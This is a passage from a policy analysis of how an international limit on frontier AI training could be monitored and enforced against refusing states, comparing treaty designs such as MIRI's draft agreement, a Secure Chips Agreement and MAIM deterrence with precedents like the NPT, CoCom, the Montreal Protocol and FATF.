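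A state might rent the chips through an ordinary company and give a false reason for the work. A nine-month order for tens of thousands of chips would attract attention, but smaller jobs might not. Scher and Thiergart think a disguised training run would be difficult to identify from measurements such as power use, though temporary access to the code would help. Cloud companies also have a commercial reason not to question large customers too closely, unless the law requires them to.

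Chips bought before an agreement are harder to monitor when the state owns and operates them. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer, so it might never cover a chip that stayed with the same owner. Inspectors could fit monitors to such chips only if the owner allowed it. A government that planned to break the agreement could buy chips openly beforehand, let the suppliers count them all, and refuse inspections later.

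### Watching the research

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s would draw about 11 kilowatts, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need larger experiments, which are easier to find.

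Scher lists 28 possible measures, though some aren't ready and some may prove undesirable. To uncover secret projects, intelligence agencies could follow chip rentals and hiring, and inspectors could interview researchers or search buildings at short notice. At known AI companies, permanent auditors could watch the work, and software could scan the code and report only suspected violations. Most of these would be useful mainly inside countries that had joined the agreement.

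Whistleblowers could expose a project in any country. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for themselves and their families might matter more to staff in a secret laboratory. If each of 200 staff had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project within a year, the chance that at least one did so would be 87%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 18%. A careful government would bring the chance closer to the lower figure by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and it could also replace many of them with AI systems.

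A research ban could slow progress even if inspectors missed some violations. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce the worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. That guess fits a commercial laboratory better than a state project that the ruler protects, because a government that wanted the research done wouldn't prosecute the people doing it.

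### False alarms

A chip can stop responding to location signals because it has broken, lost its connection or been sent for repair. If 1% of 250,000 chips were unresponsive at any time, inspectors would have 2,500 to account for, and a cluster of 1,000 could be hidden among them.

False alarms would be worst in a worldwide search. Suppose inspectors checked 1,000 sites, two of which were breaking the rules, using a method that flagged 90% of violating sites and 5% of compliant ones. They would get about 52 alarms, of which only about two would be real. In a small state with ten large data centres, the same method would produce less than one false alarm on average, and inspectors could visit all ten if the government let them.

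Every inspection of an innocent site risks exposing secrets, and a state inspected several times without cause might stop cooperating. Governments that had seen many false alarms might also hesitate to act on a real one, and a training run of a month or two would leave them little time to respond.

### When the project is no secret

A holdout might announce its project, because doing so could bring it prestige or bargaining power. Other states would then know about the project without a whistleblower, but they would still want to know how close it was to success. Satellites and delivery records would show them only the size of the machine.

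A state could also take a middle course by openly building a large data centre, saying it was for science and local businesses, and turning inspectors away. Other governments would then have to decide how to respond without proof. If they waited for certainty, the state might finish a forbidden model first, but if they acted on suspicion, they might punish it for legitimate work such as weather forecasting.

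## What could be done to a state that refuses?

Governments that suspected a holdout of training a forbidden model could refuse it supplies, penalise it, sabotage the project, attack it, or offer it something in return for stopping. Four proposals combine these tools in different ways and differ on who should use them. One relies on the United States and China acting together, one on the countries that supply AI chips, one on a group of middle powers, and one on each great power acting on its own behalf.

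### A coalition led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025 (Scher et al.) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. An Executive Council would be in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would act only when both agreed, and either country could veto decisions by the technical staff who run the agreement day to day.

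Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a state that stayed out. They could sell each other chips fairly freely, but the Council would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking equipment, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check their computations. The members could end these rentals too, to put more pressure on a holdout.

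The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, describes further penalties. Members could ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, restrict those countries' access to raw materials for AI hardware, and arrest researchers who moved abroad to do banned work. Members would also pay former AI developers to take up safer research, so a holdout would have to offer more to hire them.

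The draft would allow what it calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks on a project to seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. Any member could take them against any state, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that the state was breaking the limits to develop superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task). Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it couldn't use the action to take territory or change the regime. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review each action afterwards.

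The draft defines any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A mid-sized company that exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore in principle expose its country to attack, if the attacker judged this necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, but a government that doubts the danger would probably see the rule as a pretext. The Council is supposed to prevent abuse, but it can't censure an attack by the United States or China without the attacking country's agreement.

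A holdout also hasn't consented to any of this. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and on the claim that AI may require states to act before any harm occurs. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disputed how much earlier a state may act. Members can promise one another not to object to an attack on a holdout, but they can't make that promise for the holdout or its allies.

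Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says. Most similar agreements leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues would rather state it in the treaty, because doing so makes the consequences of defecting clearer and lets the treaty limit attacks. They also think the threat is necessary to restrain governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them.

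A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its own chip clusters, and the other members could still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. These terms would suit a government that had lost patience with the agreement and had no plans to build frontier AI, but one leaving to build it would have no reason to spend a year dismantling the clusters it needed.

### Chips only for states under safeguards

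Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a less forceful arrangement. An international agency would set standards for safe and secure AI development and check whether countries met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, supplier countries would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant. A state that fell short would lose access until it complied again. Nuclear suppliers already apply a similar rule to reactor materials.

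Belfield's standards would allow frontier training but require risk assessments before large training runs, better protection against theft and independent tests before release. States that wanted a limit on training compute could add one to the conditions of supply.

An advantage of this design is that it needs few participants and covers few goods. Advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Several stages of their production have only one manufacturer, while each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59. Belfield also expects suppliers to have commercial reasons to take part. A country that ignored the standards to attract developers would become a "compute haven", like a tax haven, and its companies could undercut the suppliers' companies.

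The suppliers would begin with a register of chips, based on reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then hold the last recorded owner responsible for any chip that went missing. Later chips might need a digital permit that the suppliers renewed regularly, and would slow down or stop without it. The suppliers could then disable delivered chips without attacking anyone, which would close the biggest gap in export controls. But a state that planned to defect would try to buy its chips before such permits became standard.

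Belfield considered several objections. He thought smuggling was insignificant, but that is hard to maintain given the scale of smuggling into China since then. He also expected large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent a system that divided the world into those who could have advanced chips and those who couldn't. China might see the agreement as hostile, but he argued that it would at least give Beijing a way to regain access to chips that American controls denied it. The United States has since opened the way for H200 sales to China without such safeguards, so Beijing has less to gain by accepting them.

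The design also depends on chips continuing to improve. Belfield argues that stockpiling doesn't work because chips go out of date within a few years or even months. That is true while Nvidia keeps bringing out better ones. But under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would stop designing more efficient AI chips and might cap production. A holdout's old chips would then stay competitive until they wore out. Threatening to withhold the next generation of chips is therefore more effective under rules that let the industry advance than under a complete halt.

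### An agreement that middle powers could start

Neither of these designs can begin without the United States. Another proposal would let middle powers begin before either superpower agreed. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Together, the European Union and India could narrowly meet both conditions, since the EU produces more than a sixth of the world's output and India has more than a sixth of its people.

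The members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. All the members would impose each penalty together, so the target couldn't concentrate its retaliation on one of them. In the most extreme cases, they would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

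The proposal starts from the weak position of countries that can't win the AI race. They can ally with a superpower, but then they have to hope that it avoids a catastrophe and still respects their independence once it has superintelligence. If they joined forces, they could make the race more expensive for both superpowers. If the coalition grew large enough, each superpower might want to join before its rival did, because whichever stayed out would face both its rival and most of the world's economy.

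The coalition's power would depend on which countries joined. The EU would bring in ASML's lithography machines, and South Korea would bring most of the high-bandwidth memory. Without these, even American companies would struggle to get new AI chips. But the United States already had roughly 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it used them for nothing else, it could do about a hundred training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once, each taking nine or ten months. An embargo on new chips would slow the growth of its computing power but would not stop it from building a frontier system.

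Critics of the proposal expect the United States to pressure members one at a time. It could threaten one with tariffs, offer another a trade deal and remind a third that it depends on American protection. The first countries to leave might get the best terms. One of the designers conceded that the first version hadn't dealt with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties would keep members in, but would also make governments more reluctant to join. The designer also argued that a government will resist the pressure if it is convinced that superintelligence would, at best, leave it under American rule. The coalition would therefore need leaders in many countries to hold this rather unusual belief firmly at the same time.

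Timing is another difficulty, because a superpower that expected superintelligence within two to five years might accept huge economic losses to get it first. The designers agree, which is why they include a right of self-defence. They hope sanctions would at least slow the project while members prepared a military threat, but few members could make a convincing one against the United States or China.

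### Threats of sabotage

The fourth design needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI. A rival with a superintelligence could use it to dominate them, or could lose control of it, which would also endanger them. Hendrycks et al. call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists to some extent because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

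Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. The second is that China would then attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of 70%, and each of the others 60% if the earlier ones hold:

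0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM delays AI by six months or more at about one in four, though setting all three of his guesses to 80% would double that. China could start with cyberattacks or hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons are further up his scale, each less likely than the last. China might hesitate to take even the lower steps if it believed it could copy American advances quickly.

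Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubt that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Spies are also unlikely to give leaders evidence good enough to start a war over, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could lead to war.

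His colleagues also question whether the threat gives a rival any reason to stop, since a state loses its project whether it abandons the work or has it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps going, because the state would have to spend money and time on protection and might choose less alarming methods to avoid attack. In the earlier compliance rule, sabotage mainly reduces the project's chance of success, as chip denial does.

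Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that rivals should intervene when AI systems begin to design their successors without human help. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, objects that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts expect this to take months or years.

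If the major powers agreed on a training compute limit for everyone, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, a larger run would be easier to recognise as a violation than a vague bid for dominance. Sabotage would then be the threatened penalty for breaking the agreement, which is roughly how Scher and colleagues use it.

Even so, the threat is safest when the target stays vulnerable. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* lists clear rules for escalation, data centres far from cities and openness about AI infrastructure among the conditions for a stable balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. But a government that takes its security seriously will want to protect its most valuable data centres.

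Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one country gains total dominance. If he is right, his proposal would lower the risk of war. But it would make a limit harder to enforce, because inspectors would have trouble finding hidden and dispersed data centres.

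### What an attack could reach

Iran's attacks on two Amazon data centres in the Emirates showed that a regional power can hit expensive computing facilities, even in a country under American military protection. They are weaker evidence that force could enforce a limit on AI. Damaging a data centre is easier than keeping it out of use for months. Iran was attacking the Gulf states anyway, so the episode doesn't show that a government would start a conflict just to stop a training run. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be buried easily. The Emirates' plans for underground sites may test that claim.

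The closest precedents are attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built, which destroyed many Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States attacked sites including the enrichment plant at Fordow. The sabotage evidently didn't end the programme, since there were still many facilities to bomb fifteen years later. But Iran could build new centrifuges itself, whereas a small state that lost its AI chips would have to find someone willing to sell it more.

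An attack also has to come before training ends. Once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights elsewhere and run them on a few chips. Destroying the data centre then would prevent the next large training run but might leave the finished model in use.

At 40% of peak speed, the first phase of Stargate UAE would need about 114 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but less than three hours to reach 10²⁴. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council ordering a visit. These deadlines leave plenty of time to interrupt a run that lasts several months. But a run just above the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be over before the accused had to acknowledge the complaint. To stop such a run, the members would have to rely on monitoring the chips in advance.

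It might be possible to stop a state's data centres without bombing them. OpenAI and Oracle could withdraw their software and staff from Stargate UAE, and hackers could disrupt a training run or damage the cooling equipment. Cutting the electricity would also work, but if the site shared a power station with a city, the attack might shut down hospitals as well. Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war, but few governments will want to choose a site because it is easier to attack.

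### What a state could gain by joining

These threats would be easier to manage if fewer states wanted to refuse. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would offer members time on the coalition's computers for approved uses, and would have rich members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Small countries might otherwise hesitate, because they have less intelligence capacity and monitoring would cost them more relative to their economies. Under the draft, only the Council's members pay for the regular budget, but a small state would still have to locate its own large chip clusters and bring them under monitoring within 120 days.

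Access to AI models is a weaker inducement during a halt, because the coalition would have no better models to offer next year and a holdout could already download an open-weight model nearly as good. If the leaders kept advancing under common rules, the offer would become more valuable each year. Belfield describes a project in which the United States and its allies would develop frontier AI together. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, where a country's place in the queue and its access to the technology depended partly on how much it paid. Such a project could give a small ally access to models it could never build, but it would exclude China and continue the development that a halt is meant to stop.

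Chips may be a better inducement because a country needs them to run any model, old or new. Suppliers also keep more influence if they deliver in stages. When the first phase of Stargate UAE opens, about 80% of the site's planned capacity will still be to come. If the UAE seized the site then and suppliers withheld the rest, it would lose four times as much computing power as it had seized. Staged delivery works less well on a state that needs only one large training run and doesn't care about later deliveries.

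For a state with dangerous neighbours, protection could be worth more than either. Scher and colleagues mention security as a possible benefit of joining, and the Gulf governments were recently reminded of its value. But a security guarantee can also shelter a violator, since an ally that expects to be defended whatever it does could refuse inspectors in relative safety. The protector would need to convince its ally beforehand that the guarantee didn't cover a forbidden AI project.

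Guarantees between the major powers are harder still. The United States could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow China's government, and Delaney suggests that it might even build this rule into its AI systems. But he doubts that any promise would bind a country too powerful for others to punish. A shared limit on AI avoids part of this problem, because neither side has to trust the other with superintelligence if neither builds it.

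### Three kinds of holdout

The four designs suit different opponents. The table shows how each would probably fare against a small state acting alone, a small state that a major power would protect, and a major power.

| Design | Small state alone | Small state with a protector | Major power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China coalition | Can cut off chips and trade, then use force | Fails if either superpower shields the state | Depends on the other superpower |
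| Secure Chips Agreement | Stops new chips but not old ones | Fails if the protector supplies chips | Slows China but can't restrain the United States |
| Middle-power agreement | Hurts trade, but a superpower may still sell chips | Protector can make up for lost trade | May slow growth if chipmaking countries join |
| MAIM | Sabotage is fairly easy | Sabotage risks war with the protector | About a 25% chance of a six-month delay, according to Delaney |

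Suppose Qatar refused to join and no major power would help it. It has no frontier-scale computing, so the members could stop its AI project by refusing to sell it chips, as long as they also kept it from smuggling or renting them. Trade sanctions would add pressure, although Qatar's gas would give its customers a reason to be lenient. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea as an example of how the world treats a defiant state. North Korea still got nuclear weapons, but it could produce its own plutonium, and Qatar can't make its own AI chips.

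In a year or two, the Emirates would be harder to deal with, because the chips could already be in the country. The members would have to persuade the government to readmit the operators, or else damage the equipment or take it by force. Barnett thinks economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough against a small number of such states, unless they had accumulated too much untracked hardware.

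Whether a refusing state has a protector matters more than whether it has chips. If the United States supported the limit, it would be the country best placed to enforce it in the Gulf, because it supplies the chips and much of the protection and could threaten to withdraw both without using force. If it shielded an Emirati project instead, it could block action in the Executive Council and the Security Council, keep supplying chips and make an attack far more dangerous. It would then be more realistic to treat the project as partly American. A superpower that had signed a limit might want a friendly state to stay out so that its own companies could continue their research there. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries about this kind of secret collaboration, and the draft would forbid members to fund or assist banned research anywhere.

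A major power has many more ways to continue than a small state. The largest known American site, Colossus 2, has about 14% as much computing power as the whole country had at the end of 2025, so destroying it would leave most of the country's computing power intact. In the Emirates, by contrast, one site will soon hold most of the country's chips suited to a frontier training run. China makes some of its own chips, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. Sanctions and sabotage could delay either of them by months, but neither the Secure Chips Agreement nor the middle-power agreement has a reliable way to make a major power stop.

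A major power can also be dangerous without being close to the frontier. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has little hope of competing with them. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' work nor steal their best models. Russia could also protect a small holdout, though it has few advanced chips to give.

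## What do earlier attempts to bind every state show?

Governments have tried before to hold every country to rules that some would rather break, including limits on weapons, trade, chemicals and banks. They faced the same problem with outsiders that governments trying to limit AI face.

| Regime | Began | Members | Pressure on outsiders | Main exceptions and violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1970 and 1975 | 191 and 48 | No nuclear supplies | Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
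| CoCom | 1949 | 17 at its largest | No advanced technology | Sales by Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg |
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 196 by 2009 | No trade in the banned chemicals | Smuggling, Russia in the 1990s, secret production in China |
| Financial Action Task Force | 1989 | About 40, with over 200 jurisdictions in its network | Lists that make banks wary | Iran, North Korea, Myanmar |
| Global minimum tax | Agreed in 2021 | 147 | Other countries collect the missing tax | United States |

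### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts international inspections, and in return may buy nuclear technology for peaceful use. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

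At first the treaty did little about states that stayed out. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Until 1992, its rules allowed a sale if inspectors could monitor the item, even if the buyer had a weapons programme elsewhere. That year the group began to insist on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear sites.

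Israel and Pakistan also stayed outside the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Larger powers helped or tolerated all four. France built Israel's reactor at Dimona, and from about 1969 the United States stopped pressing Israel to sign. The United States lifted sanctions on Pakistan in 1981, when it needed a supply route to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and restored them in 1990, after the Soviet troops had left. China backed UN sanctions on North Korea but never cut off its trade. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from its inspection rule at the request of the United States, although the group had been formed in response to India's test.

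But a protector can also stop a weapons programme. South Korea and Taiwan worked secretly on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and gave up under American pressure because they relied on the United States for their defence. When a senior Taiwanese scientist defected in 1988 with evidence of renewed work, the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. The Emirates depend on the United States in a similar way.

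The suppliers also failed to stop a private smuggling network. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. From the late 1980s his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It bought some parts in Europe, had others made in Malaysia, and shipped many of them through Dubai. The authorities seized a cargo of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003, about 16 years after the network began selling. American and British intelligence had already followed parts of the network for several years.

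Khan's customers could hope to make centrifuges themselves, whereas a small state couldn't copy the AI chips it smuggled in. However, Khan stole only instructions for making a machine, while someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product. Pakistan also needed about a decade to get from Khan's designs to a usable weapon, which gave the suppliers time to correct their mistakes, but a frontier training run takes months.

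### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. The members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

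Neutral countries could undermine the embargo by selling their own technology or passing on American goods. The United States used their need for American supplies to put pressure on them. Switzerland agreed informally in 1951 to limit its sales to the Soviet bloc, and in the 1980s the United States offered easier licensing to neutral countries that adopted similar controls.

The most notorious violation involved companies from two member countries. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sent the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the control systems. The sellers told export officials that the machines were simpler models. In 1985 a man who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom. The Japanese authorities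 at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the case became a public scandal only in 1987. Congress then banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Japan and Norway tightened their controls, but the Soviet Union kept the machines.

An informant revealed the sale, but too late to stop the delivery. Scher hopes whistleblowers would also reveal secret AI research, but a similar delay would let a holdout finish several training runs.

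CoCom's members also disagreed about how far American law should reach. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline if they used American technology or had American owners. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the restrictions within five months. The US government now uses the same kind of rule to control chips made in Taiwan. Such rules work while the companies need American technology and their governments don't object too strongly.

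The Soviet Union built missiles, submarines and spacecraft despite CoCom's embargo, though it fell years behind in computing. Historians can't easily separate the embargo's effect from that of the Soviet economic system. The Soviet Union was also a superpower with its own industry, so it resembles China more than Qatar. CoCom didn't try to bring its target into an agreement. Once the Cold War ended, the members dissolved it and set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's exports. Suppliers of AI chips might likewise lose interest in an embargo if they stopped seeing the same danger.

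### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. At first it required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by 1998, but governments later agreed that rich countries would phase them out almost completely by the end of 1995. Developing countries got an extra ten years.

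UNEP's *Article 4* sets out the Montreal Protocol's rules for trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from these states in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-member could still trade if it met the treaty's limits and reported its data, so the restrictions depended more on compliance than on membership.

South Korea shows how the trade ban could work. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), Korea's domestic production of the restricted chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics a year, and the treaty allowed members to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs. Korea joined in 1992 to protect its access to the American and European markets, though it also wanted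 technical help and had its own reasons to protect the ozone layer.

India and China had more bargaining power. Together they had nearly 40% of the world's people, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere. They wouldn't join without financial help, so in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund for developing countries. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus $80 million to cover India and China. By 1999 pledges totaled about $1.3 billion. The OECD credits the fund with bringing in both countries. After that, the market outside the treaty was so small that nearly every other country had a reason to join.

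By 1997 the Montreal Protocol had 163 parties. The 24 countries outside it had about 120 million people between them, and none was a significant producer of the chemicals it controls. Membership became universal in September 2009, 22 years after the treaty's adoption, when Timor-Leste became the 196th party (UNEP, *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification*, 2009). But the treaty could work without the last few countries.

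Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol didn't stop violations. In the 1990s smugglers traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year, partly by passing off new CFCs as recycled ones. Russia missed its deadline in 1996, and the other members mostly responded by recommending financial help. Later, emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose by about 30%, according to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* traces about 60% of the increase between 2012 and 2017 to eastern China, where factories had probably resumed production illegally.

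Scientists discovered the CFC-11 violation by measuring the air, which didn't require China's permission. They reported it in 2018, about six years after emissions began to rise, which was soon enough to limit the damage to the ozone layer. Training a model releases nothing comparable that outsiders could measure, and a six-year delay in detecting a violation would be far too long.

The treaty was also fairly cheap to obey. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont said it could bring substitutes for the main CFCs to market within five years, given the right incentives. Some of the new methods saved companies money. A state that gives up frontier AI can still use older models, but these aren't a substitute if the state wants to be ahead of its rivals.

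The ban on goods made with CFCs never took effect. Experts found that detecting traces of the chemicals would be very expensive in some products and impossible in others. Members of an AI agreement would face a similar problem if they tried to ban AI services from a country that had not joined. They could block access to its chatbot, but they could not distinguish software or drugs that its model had helped to design from any others.

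Another of the treaty's rules would be easier to copy. From 1993, a country had to count CFCs it exported to countries outside the treaty as part of its consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. An AI agreement could deduct chips sold to a country outside it from the seller's allowance.

### Lists of risky financial centres

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 governments created it in 1989 with 16 members. Its network now covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026), but most belong only through regional bodies and have little say over the standards they must meet.

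FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan to fix the problems. FATF calls on other countries to apply stricter checks or countermeasures to those on the black list. The grey list carries no formal penalty, but foreign banks may examine payments involving a listed country more closely or stop dealing with its banks. They do this to protect themselves from regulators, so FATF can put pressure on countries without a treaty or a police force.

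FATF's first lists seem to have worked. In 2000 and 2001 it examined 47 jurisdictions and listed 23, and by October 2006 it had removed them all, according to its *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*. The 23 included small financial centres such as the Bahamas and Liechtenstein, but also Israel and Russia, which both passed new laws and left the list in 2002.

Rich small states still respond to listing. The Emirates were on the FATF grey list from March 2022 to February 2024. Monaco joined it in June 2024 and left on 30 October 2026, after increasing penalties and giving its investigators more resources. The European Union still has Monaco on its own list (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

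Economists disagree about how much the grey list costs a country. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) compares money flows before and after listing, adjusting for other economic changes. It finds that inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP and that only 40–70% of the loss comes back after a country leaves the list. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates a much larger fall of 7.6% of GDP. But several older studies found little or no effect, including one that covered 38 tax havens.

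For a country with an annual output of $200 billion, roughly that of Qatar, the recent estimate implies a loss of $650 million to $1.3 billion in inflows each quarter. Losing an inflow costs less than losing the same amount of income. A government may well tighten its banking laws to avoid this loss, but the penalty is small for a state that expects a frontier AI system to be worth $100 billion.

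The lists have failed against states that had already lost most of their access to international finance. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are still on the black list. Politics can also affect which states are listed, as Russia's case shows. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put it on either list, despite Ukraine's requests.

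An AI agreement could copy FATF by publicly listing countries that break or refuse the limit. Chip sellers and cloud companies might then avoid those countries for fear of American penalties. But Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results are about financial flows and don't show that listing reduces money laundering. A government could likewise pass an AI law to get off the list while continuing a secret project. A finished data centre can also run for months without the foreign partners that a bank needs every day.

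### The global minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. Low-tax countries had attracted these companies for decades. Ireland, Hungary and Estonia held out until the final days of negotiations and then signed.

The 15% global minimum tax largely removes the benefit of staying out. Suppose a French company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring a deduction for local staff and buildings, France can collect the missing 10%, or $10 million. If France doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country can't prevent the extra tax, but it can collect the $10 million itself by raising its own tax on the company to 15%. Switzerland introduced such a top-up tax in 2024, followed by Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in 2025.

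The United States supported the global minimum tax but never passed a matching law, according to Fenwick. In 2025 Congress was considering a new tax aimed at countries whose taxes the US government considered unfair. It dropped the proposal after the other G7 governments agreed that June to accommodate the American system, according to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*. On 5 January 2026 all 147 countries and jurisdictions in the tax negotiations accepted the resulting package, according to Göbel and Behrens's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*.

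The package exempts US multinationals from both rules that let one country collect tax another has failed to charge, from financial years starting in 2026, as EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains. The official reason is that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. Other countries can apply for the same exemption, but in January only the United States qualified, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

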